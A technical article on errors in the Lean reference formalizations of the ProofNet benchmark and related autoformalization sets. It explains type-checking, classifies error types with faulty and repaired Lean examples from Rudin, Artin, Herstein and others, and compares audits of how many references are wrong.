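# Errors in the reference formalizations of ProofNet and other undergraduate-level autoformalization benchmarks

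## What is ProofNet, and what does it mean for one of its Lean statements to be wrong?

ProofNet is a collection of 371 mathematics exercises, most of them from undergraduate textbooks, each with a translation into Lean. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that lets people write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language and checks the proofs. Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues released the collection as a benchmark in *ProofNet* (2023). Researchers use it to compare systems for autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language, and to test programs that search for proofs.

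The Lean statement that accompanies an exercise is its reference formalization, or reference for short. The benchmark supplies it as the correct translation of the exercise, but *Ground False* (2026) audited 367 references and found that 204 do not express their exercises. Lean can accept such a statement because it does not check whether the statement matches the exercise.

### Lean, Mathlib and type-checking

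Lean users write mathematics as code. In Lean 4, the current version, they write definitions, theorem statements and proofs in the same language, and when they compile a file, a component called the kernel checks each proof against its statement (*An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture*, 2026). Most Lean statements use definitions from Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library, which defines the usual objects (groups, metric spaces, derivatives) and contains many proved theorems.

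Exercise 6.4.2 of Michael Artin's *Algebra* makes a convenient example. It asks for a proof that no group of order pq, where p and q are prime, is simple. The order of a group is the number of its elements, and a group is simple if it has more than one element and no normal subgroups apart from the one-element subgroup and the whole group. Azerbayev and colleagues print a language model's Lean 3 translation of this exercise as a successful one. A Lean 4 version looks like this:

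```lean
theorem order_pq_not_simple
    {G : Type*} [Group G] [Fintype G]
    {p q : ℕ}
    (hp : Nat.Prime p) (hq : Nat.Prime q)
    (hG : Fintype.card G = p * q) :
    ¬ IsSimpleGroup G := by
  sorry
```

The first line gives the theorem's name, which doesn't affect its meaning. The second introduces a variable `G`, which is a "type", a collection of objects with no structure yet. `[Group G]` gives `G` a group operation, and `[Fintype G]` makes it finite. Square brackets mark type-class assumptions, which attach a structure to an object once so that Lean can find it automatically wherever a later expression needs it. The third line introduces two natural numbers, `p` and `q`. Curly brackets mark variables that Lean can infer from the rest of the statement, so users don't have to supply them.

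The entries in round brackets are the hypotheses, each with a label before the colon and a claim after it. `hp` and `hq` are the hypotheses that `p` and `q` are prime, and `hG` is the hypothesis that the number of elements of `G` equals their product. The conclusion comes after the colon at the end of that line. `¬` means "not", so the conclusion is that `G` is not a simple group. The proof belongs after `:=`, where `sorry` is a placeholder that Lean accepts with a warning. Benchmark statements end in `sorry` because the system under test is supposed to find the proof.

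Lean can type-check such a statement without a proof. *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) explains that this checks the syntax, whether each operation receives arguments of the right kind, and whether the statement uses the library validly. The check is fast and always gives the same answer, but a false statement can pass it. If we delete `[Fintype G]` from the theorem above, Lean rejects the statement because `Fintype.card` requires `G` to be finite. If we instead delete `(hq : Nat.Prime q)`, Lean accepts the statement even though it is now false, because `p` could be 2 and `q` could be 30, and there is a simple group with 60 elements.

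### How the benchmark came about

Azerbayev and colleagues took their exercises from eight textbooks and from the Putnam Competition, an annual contest for North American undergraduates. The analysis exercises come from Rudin, Pugh, and Stein and Shakarchi; the linear algebra from Axler; the abstract algebra from Dummit and Foote, Herstein, and Artin; and the topology from Munkres. Exercises could depend only on results that undergraduate courses commonly teach, which excluded chains of dependent sub-questions and unusual notation. They also left out word problems, exercises that ask for an unknown quantity, and fields where Mathlib still had little material, such as Euclidean geometry and combinatorics.

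They also avoided statements that Mathlib already contained or would probably add later, because those statements might have been in language models' training data. As a result, the formalizations of these exercises could not be compared with library versions that had machine-checked proofs.

Each ProofNet item consists of an informal statement, an informal proof and a Lean 3 statement, but no Lean proof. The first *ProofNet* paper (Azerbayev, Piotrowski and Avigad, 2022), presented at a NeurIPS workshop, described a smaller version with 297 items, 100 of which had informal proofs. The full set is split into 185 validation items, which developers may use to tune a system, and 186 test items.

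Azerbayev and colleagues say only that "human annotators proficient in Lean" wrote the Lean statements, and they don't mention anyone else checking them. When Poiroux (2024) proposed a corrected set in *ProofNet fix*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, another user, Jason Rute, objected that errors were inevitable in an automatic translation, then withdrew the remark, saying he had misremembered. The maintainers did make some repairs. In *proofnet*, the dataset repository of the Hoskinson Center for Formal Mathematics, the latest change to both data files is labelled "fixed a few errors", but the loading script has the same label, so the errors may have been technical.

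ProofNet is mainly used to test proving systems and translation systems. A proving system receives the reference and has to find a Lean proof of it. A translation system receives the informal text and has to produce a Lean statement, which researchers then judge against the text or compare with the reference. Lean 4 has since replaced Lean 3, and there are several ports of the references. Vishwakarma and a colleague made the first one by hand (*ProofNet ported in Lean 4*, 2024).

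### The first scores

Azerbayev and colleagues tested translation and left formal proving to later work. They gave Code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model for program code, a prompt with twelve worked examples followed by the exercise. Its answers type-checked 23.7% of the time and were correct 13.4% of the time. In a variant called prompt retrieval, they used the model's first attempt to find the four closest of 90,530 Mathlib statements, then put those in the prompt for a second attempt. This raised the share of correct answers to 16.1%, the paper's best result. The team also tested two smaller models of its own. Neither got anything right from examples alone, but the smaller one reached 3.2% after further training on synthetic pairs of informal and formal statements.

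Those percentages are out of date. Poiroux and colleagues later measured 31.0% for GPT-4o, and 45.1% when they generated 50 translations of each exercise and selected one.

People judged the translations by hand in both studies. Azerbayev and colleagues did so because they knew of no general way to decide automatically whether two differently written Lean statements have the same mathematical content. Errors in the references therefore did not directly affect the early scores, as they would have if a program had compared each answer with the reference. The early scores also show that type-checking and correctness are only loosely related. Retrieval nearly doubled the share of answers that type-checked, from 23.7% to 45.2%, but raised the share of correct answers by only 2.7 points. More than half of the answers that type-checked without retrieval were correct, compared with a little over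 a third of those that type-checked with it.

### Why a wrong reference goes unnoticed

The annotators had the same automatic check as the models, and it tests only whether a statement is well-formed. Proving each reference in Lean would have caught some of the errors, since a false statement can't be proved. ProofNet has no such proofs, and *Ground False* says its users have taken the references "on faith".

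Even if every formal statement had a proof, some could still misstate their exercises. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. The kernel cannot check whether that statement matches the exercise, because the English text is not part of its input.

One of their examples is the phrase "positive integer". Lean's natural numbers, `ℕ`, begin at 0, so a translator who uses them has to add a hypothesis such as `0 < n`. Suppose an invented exercise asks for a proof that n < 2n for every positive integer n, and the translator forgets:

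```lean
theorem lt_double (n : ℕ) : n < 2 * n := by
  sorry
```

The statement type-checks, but it is false because it reduces to 0 < 0 when n = 0. The same mistake can make an exercise too easy. Suppose the exercise is to show that 7 divides 2ⁿ − 1 for some positive integer n, where the smallest answer is 3. If it is written as `∃ n : ℕ, 7 ∣ 2 ^ n - 1`, it can be proved by taking n = 0, since 2⁰ − 1 is 0 and 7 divides 0. The kernel will accept this proof because it is a valid proof of the statement as written.

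One of ProofNet's wrong Lean statements is the opening illustration in the paper by Azerbayev and colleagues. The exercise is to prove that every group of order 312 has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. (A Sylow p-subgroup is a largest subgroup in which the order of every element is a power of p.) The Lean reference requires only a natural number p and a normal Sylow p-subgroup, and omits the conditions that p is prime and divides 312. It can therefore be proved with p = 5, because the only Sylow 5-subgroup of a group of order 312 consists of the identity element, and that subgroup is always normal. The intended proof, with p = 13, needs a counting argument that the Lean version does not. The informal proof beside it concerns a group of order 351 and evidently belongs to another exercise.

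### What counts as faithful

A formal statement is faithful if it expresses the same claim as the informal one. A misformalization is a formal statement that type-checks but is not faithful. It can still be a true theorem, as the reference about groups of order 312 is. Logical equivalence is not a sufficient test of faithfulness, because any two provable statements are equivalent. Someone has to compare the Lean with the English. *ProofPatch* (2026), a paper on a tool for reviewing Lean statements, reports that automatic tests of the Lean text alone exposed only 5 to 8% of the unfaithful statements in a labelled set. The tests looked for counterexamples, contradictory hypotheses and unnecessary hypotheses.

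Poiroux and colleagues call a translation correct if it is "semantically equivalent" to the informal statement. This usual standard assumes that the informal statement has one definite meaning, but the meaning of a textbook exercise often depends on earlier pages. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, discuss an exercise from Axler about a vector space V. The ProofNet reference takes V over the complex numbers, which the wording of the exercise does not rule out. But earlier in the book Axler lets the scalars be real or complex, so the reference covers only one of two cases. The experts behind ProofNet-Verified, the corrected set released with *Ground False*, judged the reference unfaithful and replaced it. Feng and colleagues also assembled 146 pairs of informal and formal statements without the surrounding text, and their annotators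 judged that 85 of the pairs could not be labeled faithful or unfaithful. The set was built to include such cases, so the proportion is not an estimate for textbooks in general.

Even with the context, people differ over how closely a Lean statement must match the text to count as the same. *Fyan* (2026), which describes a system for formalizing whole documents, relabeled 300 statements under a single rule requiring the Lean to restate the text, with no differences except conversions that a reader sees at a glance. This changed 56 labels from consistent to inconsistent, and none the other way.

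A stricter reader does not always reject more translations, though. Another exercise from Artin supposes a ring R with an ideal M such that every element outside M has a multiplicative inverse, and asks for a proof that M is the only maximal ideal of R. Azerbayev and colleagues present a model's translation of it as "correct and idiomatic". But the Lean theorem is false when M is the whole of R. The hypothesis then holds trivially because no element lies outside M, and the conclusion fails because a maximal ideal is by definition smaller than the ring. The English sentence has the same gap, but a mathematician assumes without noticing that M is not all of R. The translation is therefore acceptable as a literal restatement but not as the theorem Artin meant.

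## What kinds of error do the references contain?

In PAug's copy of ProofNet# on Hugging Face, the exercise about the ideal M has an extra hypothesis, `∃ x : R, x ∉ M`, which rules out the case where M is the whole ring. Many errors in the references are as small as the omission of this hypothesis. A missing condition, a wrong letter or a library term with an unexpected meaning can make a reference false or trivial to prove.

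Most of the errors predate the Lean 4 ports. Poiroux and colleagues found that the ports they started from were direct translations of the Lean 3 references with minimal changes, and Poiroux saw a significant portion of the errors in the Lean 3 version too. The faulty statements below come from one of the early Lean 4 ports unless attributed to ProofNet# or Lean 3.

### The two classification schemes

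*Ground False* classifies errors by provability, logical strength and root cause. By provability, 104 references are false and 100 are unfaithful but not false. A reference is logically weaker than its exercise if it follows easily from the exercise, and stronger if the exercise follows easily from it. The word "easily" is needed because all provable statements are equivalent in strict logic. Anything that follows from a true exercise is true, so a false reference for a true exercise cannot be merely weaker. The root cause is the mistake itself, such as a forgotten hypothesis.

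Ammanamanchi and colleagues sort faults by where they arise and what repair they need. For Lean statements that misstate the exercise they have four groups:

- specification: the Lean leaves out conditions or adds incorrect ones;
- formalization: the Lean mistranslates the goal or a premise, or has hypotheses that contradict each other;
- domain and definition: the Lean uses the wrong type or the wrong Mathlib concept;
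- Lean encoding: the Lean runs into a peculiarity of Lean's arithmetic, such as subtraction that stops at 0.

Their other groups cover proof-checking loopholes and maintenance problems, which include errors in the informal text. *FormalRx* (2026) has a finer scheme, with separate codes for missing, redundant and incorrect premises.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe specification errors as leaving a statement valid but weaker, and therefore easier to prove. This description fits omissions from the conclusion but not from the hypotheses. Omitting a hypothesis makes the statement stronger, because the theorem then covers more cases, and the conclusion may fail in some of them.

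### Missing and extra conditions

Rudin's exercise 1.8 is to prove that no order turns the complex numbers into an ordered field.

```lean
-- faulty
¬ ∃ (r : ℂ → ℂ → Prop), IsLinearOrder ℂ r
-- repaired
¬ ∃ (r : ℂ → ℂ → Prop), IsLinearOrder ℂ r ∧
    (∀ x y z, r x y → r (x + z) (y + z)) ∧
    (∀ x y, r 0 x → r 0 y → r 0 (x * y))
```

The faulty line states that the complex numbers have no linear order. This makes the reference false, because they can be ordered by real part, with ties broken by imaginary part. In an ordered field, the order must also be compatible with addition and multiplication, and the last two lines of the repair add those conditions.

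Exercise 3.21 concerns a sequence of closed, nonempty, bounded sets in a complete metric space, each containing the next, with diameters that tend to 0. The exercise is to show that exactly one point lies in all of them.

```lean
-- faulty
(hE : ∀ n, E n ⊃ E (n + 1))
-- repaired
(hE : ∀ n, E (n + 1) ⊆ E n)
(hC : ∀ n, IsClosed (E n) ∧ (E n).Nonempty ∧
    Bornology.IsBounded (E n))
```

The faulty version is too general because it omits the hypothesis that the sets are closed. The open intervals from 0 to 1/(n+1) satisfy the remaining hypotheses, but no point lies in all of them, so the reference is false. The reference is also too narrow, because Lean's `⊃` requires strict containment, while Rudin's ⊃ allows the sets to be equal. It therefore excludes a sequence that repeats the same one-point set.

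A condition missing from the conclusion usually makes a reference weaker. The exercise on groups of order 312, whose original reference left out the requirements on p, is an example. ProofNet# restores them:

```lean
∃ (p : ℕ) (P : Sylow p G), p.Prime ∧ (p ∣ card G) ∧ P.Normal
```

Extra content in a conclusion makes it stronger. Axler's exercise 5.4 is to show that if S and T are linear maps with ST = TS, then the null space of T − λI is invariant under S, meaning that S maps it into itself. The ProofNet# reference states that the image of the null space under S equals the whole null space. This is false if S is the zero map and the null space contains a nonzero vector. Replacing `=` with `≤` corrects the reference.

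Hypotheses can also contradict each other, which makes the statement vacuous. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example from CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. One problem concerns an infinite word with minimal period N, and an early Lean version expressed "minimal" by requiring that no natural number below N is a period. But 0 is below N, and in Lean 0 counts as a period of every word, because shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged. No word satisfies the hypotheses, so any conclusion follows.

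### Dropped parts of an exercise

The ProofNet# reference for Dummit and Foote's exercise 4.3.26 leaves out the group G that the exercise is about. G is a transitive group of permutations of a finite set with more than one element, which means that for any two elements, some permutation in G takes the first to the second. The exercise is to find a permutation in G that moves every element.

```lean
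-- faulty (ProofNet#)
(h_tran : ∀ a b : α, ∃ σ : Equiv.Perm α, σ a = b) :
∃ σ : Equiv.Perm α, ∀ a : α, σ a ≠ a
-- repaired
(G : Subgroup (Equiv.Perm α))
(h_tran : ∀ a b : α, ∃ σ ∈ G, σ a = b) :
∃ σ ∈ G, ∀ a : α, σ a ≠ a
```

The faulty version allows any permutation of the set. The hypothesis is then always true, because any element can be swapped with any other, and the conclusion is easy to prove by arranging the elements in a circle and moving each one place along. The reference is true but much weaker than the exercise, where the hard part is finding the permutation inside G.

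Sometimes the reference is missing a pair of absolute value bars. In an exercise from Stein and Shakarchi, a bounded holomorphic function on the unit disc is not identically zero and has zeros z₁, z₂, …, and the task is to show that the sum of 1 − |zₙ| is finite. The reference has `1 - zeros i` in place of 1 − |zₙ|. Adding the bars is not enough to repair it, because `zeros` is an infinite sequence that may list the same zero repeatedly. For f(z) = z, every entry has to be 0, so the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite with or without the bars.

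### Wrong number systems

The phrase "positive integer" leads to errors when a formalization allows zero. Herstein's exercise 2.1.26 is to prove that, for each element a of a finite group, there is a positive integer n such that aⁿ is the identity. If n can be 0, the statement is trivial because a⁰ is always the identity.

```lean
-- faulty
∃ (n : ℕ), a ^ n = 1
-- repaired
∃ (n : ℕ), 0 < n ∧ a ^ n = 1
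```

In the faulty version, n = 0 is a solution for every element of every group, finite or not, so the reference is trivially true.

Rudin's exercise 2.29 shows the opposite effect. It is to prove that every open set of real numbers is a union of at most countably many disjoint segments, where a segment is the set of numbers between two endpoints. The reference takes both endpoints to be real numbers, so every segment is bounded. The whole real line is open, but it is not a union of disjoint bounded segments, because it would have to break apart at their endpoints. The theorem is true only if a segment may extend to infinity. Mathlib has a type for this, `EReal`, which adds ∞ and −∞ to the real numbers:

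```lean
-- faulty
∃ a b : ℝ, f n = {x | a < x ∧ x < b}
-- repaired
∃ a b : EReal, f n = {x : ℝ | a < x ∧ x < b}
```

### Quantifiers, variables and scope

A quantifier is a "for all" or a "there exists", and its scope is the part of the formula where its variable has a meaning. A condensation point of a set E is a point whose every neighbourhood contains uncountably many points of E. Rudin's exercise 2.27 is to show that if E is uncountable, at most countably many of its points are not condensation points of E.

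```lean
-- faulty
P = {x | ∀ U ∈ 𝓝 x, (P ∩ E).Nonempty ∧ ¬ Set.Countable (P ∩ E)}
-- repaired
P = {x | ∀ U ∈ 𝓝 x, ¬ Set.Countable (U ∩ E)}
```

`𝓝 x` stands for the neighbourhoods of x. The faulty line introduces a neighbourhood `U` but never uses it, and has `P`, the set the line is supposed to define, where `U` should be. The empty set satisfies this circular definition. If P is empty, all of the uncountably many points of E lie outside P, so the reference is false.

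The reference for an exercise from Stein and Shakarchi contains a similar error. The exercise is to prove that a function f, analytic on the complex plane, is a polynomial if its power series around each point z₀ has at least one coefficient equal to 0. The reference requires the series to converge to `f z₀` instead of `f z`. Every function satisfies this condition, because the first coefficient can be f(z₀) and all the others 0. The reference therefore implies, falsely, that every function on the complex plane is a polynomial.

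The reference for Rudin's exercise 3.13, on the product of two absolutely convergent series, has an unnecessary `λ i =>` inside a sum that already runs over `i`. This creates a function of a new variable with the same name, so the expression adds up n copies of one function instead of n different terms. The sum converges only if that function is zero everywhere, so the reference is false. It also omits the absolute values that "converges absolutely" requires.

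Other slips affect a single symbol. In exercise 5.5, a certain difference should tend to 0, but in the reference it tends to infinity. In exercise 5.17, f is three times differentiable on the interval from −1 to 1, but two of the three differentiability hypotheses are missing a minus sign and use `Set.Icc 1 1`, the interval from 1 to 1. The function that is 0 for negative x and x² for positive x then satisfies all the formal hypotheses but not the conclusion.

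One error can also hide another. Exercise 5.3 is to show that if g has a bounded derivative, then x + εg(x) is one-to-one for small enough ε. Both versions below also have the hypothesis that `deriv g`, Mathlib's derivative of g, is bounded. In them, `f ε` is short for the function x + εg(x).

```lean
-- faulty
(hg : Continuous g) :
∃ N, ∀ ε > 0, ε < N → Function.Injective (f ε)
-- repaired
(hg : Differentiable ℝ g) :
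∃ N > 0, ∀ ε > 0, ε < N → Function.Injective (f ε)
```

The faulty version does not require the bound `N` to be positive, so taking N = 0 leaves no ε to consider and finishes the proof. Adding only `N > 0` would make the reference false. Mathlib's `deriv` has the value 0 wherever a function has no derivative, so a continuous function with no derivative anywhere counts as having a bounded one. For such a g the conclusion fails for every ε, because a continuous injective function is monotone and therefore has a derivative almost everywhere.

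The same thing happens in Exercise 3.7, which is to prove that if Σaₙ converges and no aₙ is negative, then Σ√aₙ/n converges. The reference omits the condition on the sign. It also divides every term by `n`, the length of the partial sum, instead of by the index `i`. The result is the average of the first n square roots, which tends to 0 whenever Σaₙ converges, so the reference is a true theorem, but about averages. If we correct only the index, the statement becomes false because the sign condition is still missing. For example, suppose aₙ is, for large n, 1/(log n)² when n is even and −1/(log n)² when n is odd. Then Σaₙ converges, but Lean replaces the square roots of the negative terms with 0, and the remaining terms 1/(n log n) have an infinite sum.

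### The wrong Mathlib concept

Some terms have different meanings in Mathlib and in textbooks. Rudin's exercise 4.15 is to prove that every continuous open mapping from the real line to itself is monotonic. A monotonic function in Rudin may be increasing or decreasing, but Mathlib's `Monotone` covers only increasing functions. A formalization that concludes `Monotone f` is therefore false, since f(x) = −x is continuous and open but decreasing.

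```lean
-- faulty
Monotone f
-- repaired
Monotone f ∨ Antitone f
```

The reference for exercise 2.19 is true but stronger than the exercise, because it uses a different definition of "separated". The exercise asks for a proof that two disjoint closed sets in a metric space are separated, which for Rudin means that neither set meets the closure of the other. A closed set is its own closure, so the proof takes one line. The reference uses `SeparatedNhds`, which requires the two sets to lie inside disjoint open sets. This also holds in every metric space, but proving it takes a real argument (or a citation from Mathlib).

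A larger group of errors comes from confusing a property with a structure. Herstein's exercise 2.1.21 is to show that a group of order 5 is abelian. In *less proofnet lean4 ranked*, a dataset that contains ProofNet items in Lean 3, the conclusion of this exercise is `comm_group G`, the type of all abelian group structures on the set G, regardless of the operation G already has. Any set with five elements has such a structure, because we can label the elements 0 to 4 and add modulo 5. The same error appears in Lean 4 in exercise 2.2.3, where the statement begins with `def` instead of `theorem` because a Lean 4 theorem must be a proposition. The faithful conclusion is `∀ a b : G, a * b = b * a`, the form that ProofNet# uses for similar exercises.

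When the exercise is to show that something is not a group, the same confusion produces a false statement. Dummit and Foote's exercise 1.1.5 is to prove that for n > 1 the residue classes modulo n do not form a group under multiplication. In ProofNet# the conclusion is `IsEmpty (Group (ZMod n))`, which means that the set of residue classes has no group structure. This is false because the set is a group under addition. A faithful version has to refer to multiplication, for example by stating that some class has no inverse: `∃ x : ZMod n, ∀ y, x * y ≠ 1`.

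Exercise 1.6.4 in the same book is to show that the nonzero real numbers and the nonzero complex numbers are not isomorphic as groups under multiplication.

```lean
-- faulty (ProofNet#)
IsEmpty (Multiplicative ℝ ≃* Multiplicative ℂ)
-- repaired
IsEmpty (ℝˣ ≃* ℂˣ)
```

Despite its name, `Multiplicative ℝ` in Mathlib is the group of real numbers under addition, written with a multiplication sign. The group of nonzero real numbers under multiplication is `ℝˣ`. The additive groups of the real and complex numbers are isomorphic, because both are vector spaces of the same infinite dimension over the rational numbers, so the reference is false, though no small counterexample would reveal it.

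### Rudin's exercise 2.28

Exercise 2.28 is to prove that every closed set in a separable metric space is the union of a perfect set, which may be empty, and a set that is at most countable. (A space is separable if some countable subset comes arbitrarily close to every point.) A set is perfect if it is closed and each of its points is a limit point, which means that every neighbourhood of the point contains another point of the set. The interval from 0 to 1 is perfect. The one-point set {0} is not, since 0 has no other points of the set near it. A proof has to find the perfect part inside an arbitrary closed set, for instance by collecting its condensation points. In the ProofNet# reference, which Ammanamanchi and colleagues print as correct, X is a separable metric space and A is a closed set in it. The conclusion is:

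```lean
∃ P₁ P₂ : Set X, A = P₁ ∪ P₂ ∧ Perfect P₁ ∧ Set.Countable P₂
```

According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, Mathlib had no `Perfect` when ProofNet came out, so the original annotators described a perfect set as one that is closed and equal to its set of cluster points. Ammanamanchi and colleagues treat this description and `Perfect` as equivalent in informal mathematics, and cite the change as an example of version drift, in which a benchmark gradually becomes outdated as its library develops.

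They are right if "cluster point" means limit point. A closed set contains all its limit points, and every point of a perfect set is a limit point of it, so a perfect set equals its set of limit points. But Mathlib's `ClusterPt` means something different. Mathlib represents a set P as a filter, the principal filter `𝓟 P`, and `ClusterPt x (𝓟 P)` means that every neighbourhood of x contains some point of P, which may be x itself. So 0 is a cluster point of {0}, and in general the cluster points of P make up its closure. A set equals its closure exactly when it is closed, so the second condition only repeats the first.

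If the older reference uses `ClusterPt` in this way, its conclusion amounts to this:

```lean
∃ P₁ P₂ : Set X, A = P₁ ∪ P₂ ∧
    IsClosed P₁ ∧ P₁ = {x | ClusterPt x (𝓟 P₁)} ∧ Set.Countable P₂
```

Taking P₁ = A and P₂ = ∅ proves the reference theorem. Their union is A, the empty set is countable, and A is closed by hypothesis and therefore equal to its set of cluster points. This proof does not use separability or produce a perfect set. The reference is true but far weaker than the exercise, so the change to `Perfect` repairs an error. An appendix by Ammanamanchi and colleagues describes the old condition slightly differently, as closed with every point a cluster point, but the two descriptions are equivalent because every point of a set is a cluster point of the set in Mathlib's sense.

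`AccPt` (accumulation point) matches Rudin's notion because it leaves out x itself, and Mathlib's `Perfect` uses it. The older version would be equivalent to the new one if it used `AccPt` instead of `ClusterPt`.

The corrected reference is not hard to prove either, because Mathlib now contains the Cantor–Bendixson theorem for all spaces with a countable base. These include the separable metric spaces, so the exercise is a case of the theorem.

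### Lean's total functions

In ordinary mathematics 1/0 has no value, but a function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib assigns one by convention. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the common cases: dividing by 0 gives 0, the square root of a negative number is 0, and subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. They also wrongly give 0 as the logarithm of a negative number. Mathlib takes the logarithm of the absolute value, so `Real.log (-2)` equals log 2.

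These conventions are consistent and harmless in a proof whose hypotheses exclude the artificial values. But in a benchmark statement they can turn an undefined expression into a false claim. Rudin's exercise 5.7 is a simple form of L'Hôpital's rule: if f(x) = g(x) = 0, both derivatives exist at x and g′(x) ≠ 0, then f(t)/g(t) tends to f′(x)/g′(x) as t approaches x. In the Lean below, `L` stands for the limit f′(x)/g′(x).

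```lean
-- faulty
Tendsto (λ x => f x / g x) (𝓝 x) (𝓝 L)
-- repaired
Tendsto (λ t => f t / g t) (𝓝[≠] x) (𝓝 L)
```

In Lean, a limit along `𝓝 x` includes the value at x, while a limit along `𝓝[≠] x` excludes it. The reference uses `𝓝 x`, which makes it false. For example, let f(t) = g(t) = t and x = 0. The quotient f(t)/g(t) is 1 everywhere except at 0, where Lean computes 0/0 = 0, so the quotient does not tend to 1 along `𝓝 0` as it should. The reference also states its hypotheses at 0 but its conclusion at an arbitrary x, so a repair has to change the filter and move the hypotheses to x.

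Mathlib has similar conventions for less familiar functions, such as upper limits and diameters. Rudin's exercise 3.5 is to show that the upper limit of aₙ + bₙ is at most the sum of the separate upper limits, except where that sum has the form ∞ − ∞. The reference works in the real numbers, where Mathlib gives a sequence with no upper bound the upper limit 0. Let aₙ be 0 for even n and n for odd n, and let bₙ be −1 for even n and −n for odd n. Then aₙ + bₙ alternates between −1 and 0, so its upper limit is 0. The separate upper limits should be ∞ and −1, but in Lean they are 0 and −1, which add up to −1, so the inequality fails. Mathlib also gives an unbounded set the diameter 0, so the word "bounded" in exercise 3.21 matters more in Lean than in the book. Without it, the half-lines from n to infinity would be a counterexample, because they are closed and nested and have diameter 0 in Lean,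 but have no point in common.

The clearest example of a natural subtraction error that Ammanamanchi and colleagues give comes from FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 Lean problems. The problem is to show that N contains M, where M is the set of numbers a² + 1, N is the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, and a and b are positive integers. With natural numbers, b² − 4b is 0 for b = 1, 2 and 3, so N loses the elements 1 and 2. The inclusion fails because 2 belongs to M, and M now contains N instead.

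Many uses of division and natural-number subtraction are harmless. The reference for the integral of sin x / x from 0 to infinity includes the point where Lean computes 0/0, but the value at a single point does not affect an integral. In the product of two series, the index `i - j` is a subtraction of natural numbers, but `j` never exceeds `i`, so the result is the same as for integers.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers for such patterns and published counts by category. The ProofNet version they call "original" is a Lean 4 port distributed with the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5.

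| Finding | Lean 4 port | ProofNet# |
|---|---|---|
| Possible division by zero | 13 | 11 |
| Possibly truncated natural subtraction | 8 | 6 |
| Integer division | 3 | 4 |
| Function possibly outside its domain | 8 | 8 |
| Counterexample found | 5 | 1 |
| All findings, including smaller categories | 82 | 67 |

Apart from the counterexamples, these are warnings. The checkers report a division whenever they cannot prove that the denominator is nonzero, even if it makes no difference to the theorem. The total falls by only 15 between the port and ProofNet#, although Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 entries, so these checks could not detect most of the mistakes they corrected. For instance, the checks miss the use of `Monotone` for "monotonic" because it involves no suspicious arithmetic.

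### Errors in the informal source

Some errors are already present in the English. An exercise from Stein and Shakarchi is to show that the power series Σzⁿ/n converges at every point of the unit circle except z = 1. In the port's informal text the exponent has slipped down, so that the series appears as "zn/n", and the Lean follows it:

```lean
-- faulty
s = (λ n => ∑ i in (range n), i * z / i)
-- repaired
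s = (λ n => ∑ i in (range n), z ^ i / i)
```

Every term of the faulty sum after the first equals z, so the sum grows without limit. The reference is false, even though it is an almost literal translation of the text beside it.

Other texts omit a condition that a mathematician would supply. Another exercise from the same book is to prove that a holomorphic function on an open set is constant if its imaginary part is constant. This is true only if the open set is connected, which neither the English nor the Lean requires. On two separate discs, the function could be 0 on one and 1 on the other. Herstein's exercise 2.3.16 is to show that a group with no proper subgroups is cyclic of prime order, but neither version excludes the group with one element.

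The Lean can also be better than the English. Rudin's exercise 1.18 is to show that in a space of at least two dimensions every vector x has a nonzero vector y at right angles to it, and Rudin then asks whether this is also true in one dimension. ProofNet turns that question into a statement to prove: for x in one-dimensional space, there is no nonzero y with x · y = 0. This fails when x = 0. The reference is different:

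```lean
-- literal translation of the informal text: false
∀ (x : ℝ), ¬ ∃ (y : ℝ), y ≠ 0 ∧ x * y = 0
-- the reference: true
¬ ∀ (x : ℝ), ∃ (y : ℝ), y ≠ 0 ∧ x * y = 0
```

The reference reverses the order of "not" and "for all" in ProofNet's text. It means that some x has no such y, which is the correct answer to the question in Rudin's book but is unfaithful to ProofNet's wording.

### How the schemes fit together

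The root-cause axis of *Ground False* covers roughly the same ground as the groups of Ammanamanchi and colleagues, while provability and logical strength describe the consequences. A cause does not determine its consequence, as the ProofNet examples show:

| Cause | Group | Effect on the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis missing | Specification | Stronger, often false (Rudin 3.21) |
| Condition missing from the conclusion | Specification | Usually weaker (order 312) |
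| Wrong variable or scope | Formalization | False (Rudin 2.27), or true but about something else (Rudin 3.7) |
| Wrong number system | Domain and definition | Trivial (Herstein 2.1.26) or false (Rudin 2.29) |
| Wrong Mathlib concept | Domain and definition | False (Rudin 4.15) or stronger and true (Rudin 2.19) |
| Artificial value of a total function | Lean encoding | False (Rudin 5.7) or no effect (sin x / x) |
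| Error in the informal text | Maintenance | Often false, even if the translation is literal (Herstein 2.3.16) |

The groups overlap. Ammanamanchi and colleagues treat a missing `0 < n` as a domain error in their main text and as a specification error in their appendix. They place missing subgoals under formalization in their table of faults and under specification in the appendix. They also list "unprovable statements" as a kind of maintenance problem, although a statement is usually unprovable because of one of the other faults. Rudin's exercise 4.15, for example, would count as an unprovable statement, a domain error and a definition error. A count by category would therefore depend on which label an annotator chose first. For references with two faults, such as Rudin's exercises 3.7 and 5.3, a single label would also leave out the error that appears once the other is fixed.

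## How many of ProofNet's references are wrong, and why do the audits disagree?

Estimates of the share of wrong references range from about a quarter to more than half. In November 2024 Poiroux put it above 25%. He and his colleagues later found mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries, or 31.8%. In 2026 *Ground False* judged 204 of 367 references unfaithful, or 56%. The later auditors had better tools for finding errors, which explains some of the difference. Auditors also disagree about how closely the Lean statement must follow the English.

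### The four audits

| Auditors | Date | References examined | Method and criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poiroux | November 2024 | Lean 4 ports then in use | Personal estimate; "different semantic meaning" | More than 25% |
| Poiroux and colleagues | 2025 | Two Lean 4 ports | Reading, proof search, counterexample search; semantic equivalence | 118 of 371 (31.8%) |
| Ammanamanchi and colleagues | 2026 | DeepSeek's Lean 4 port | Automatic checkers, which ignore the English | 82 warnings, 5 proved defects |
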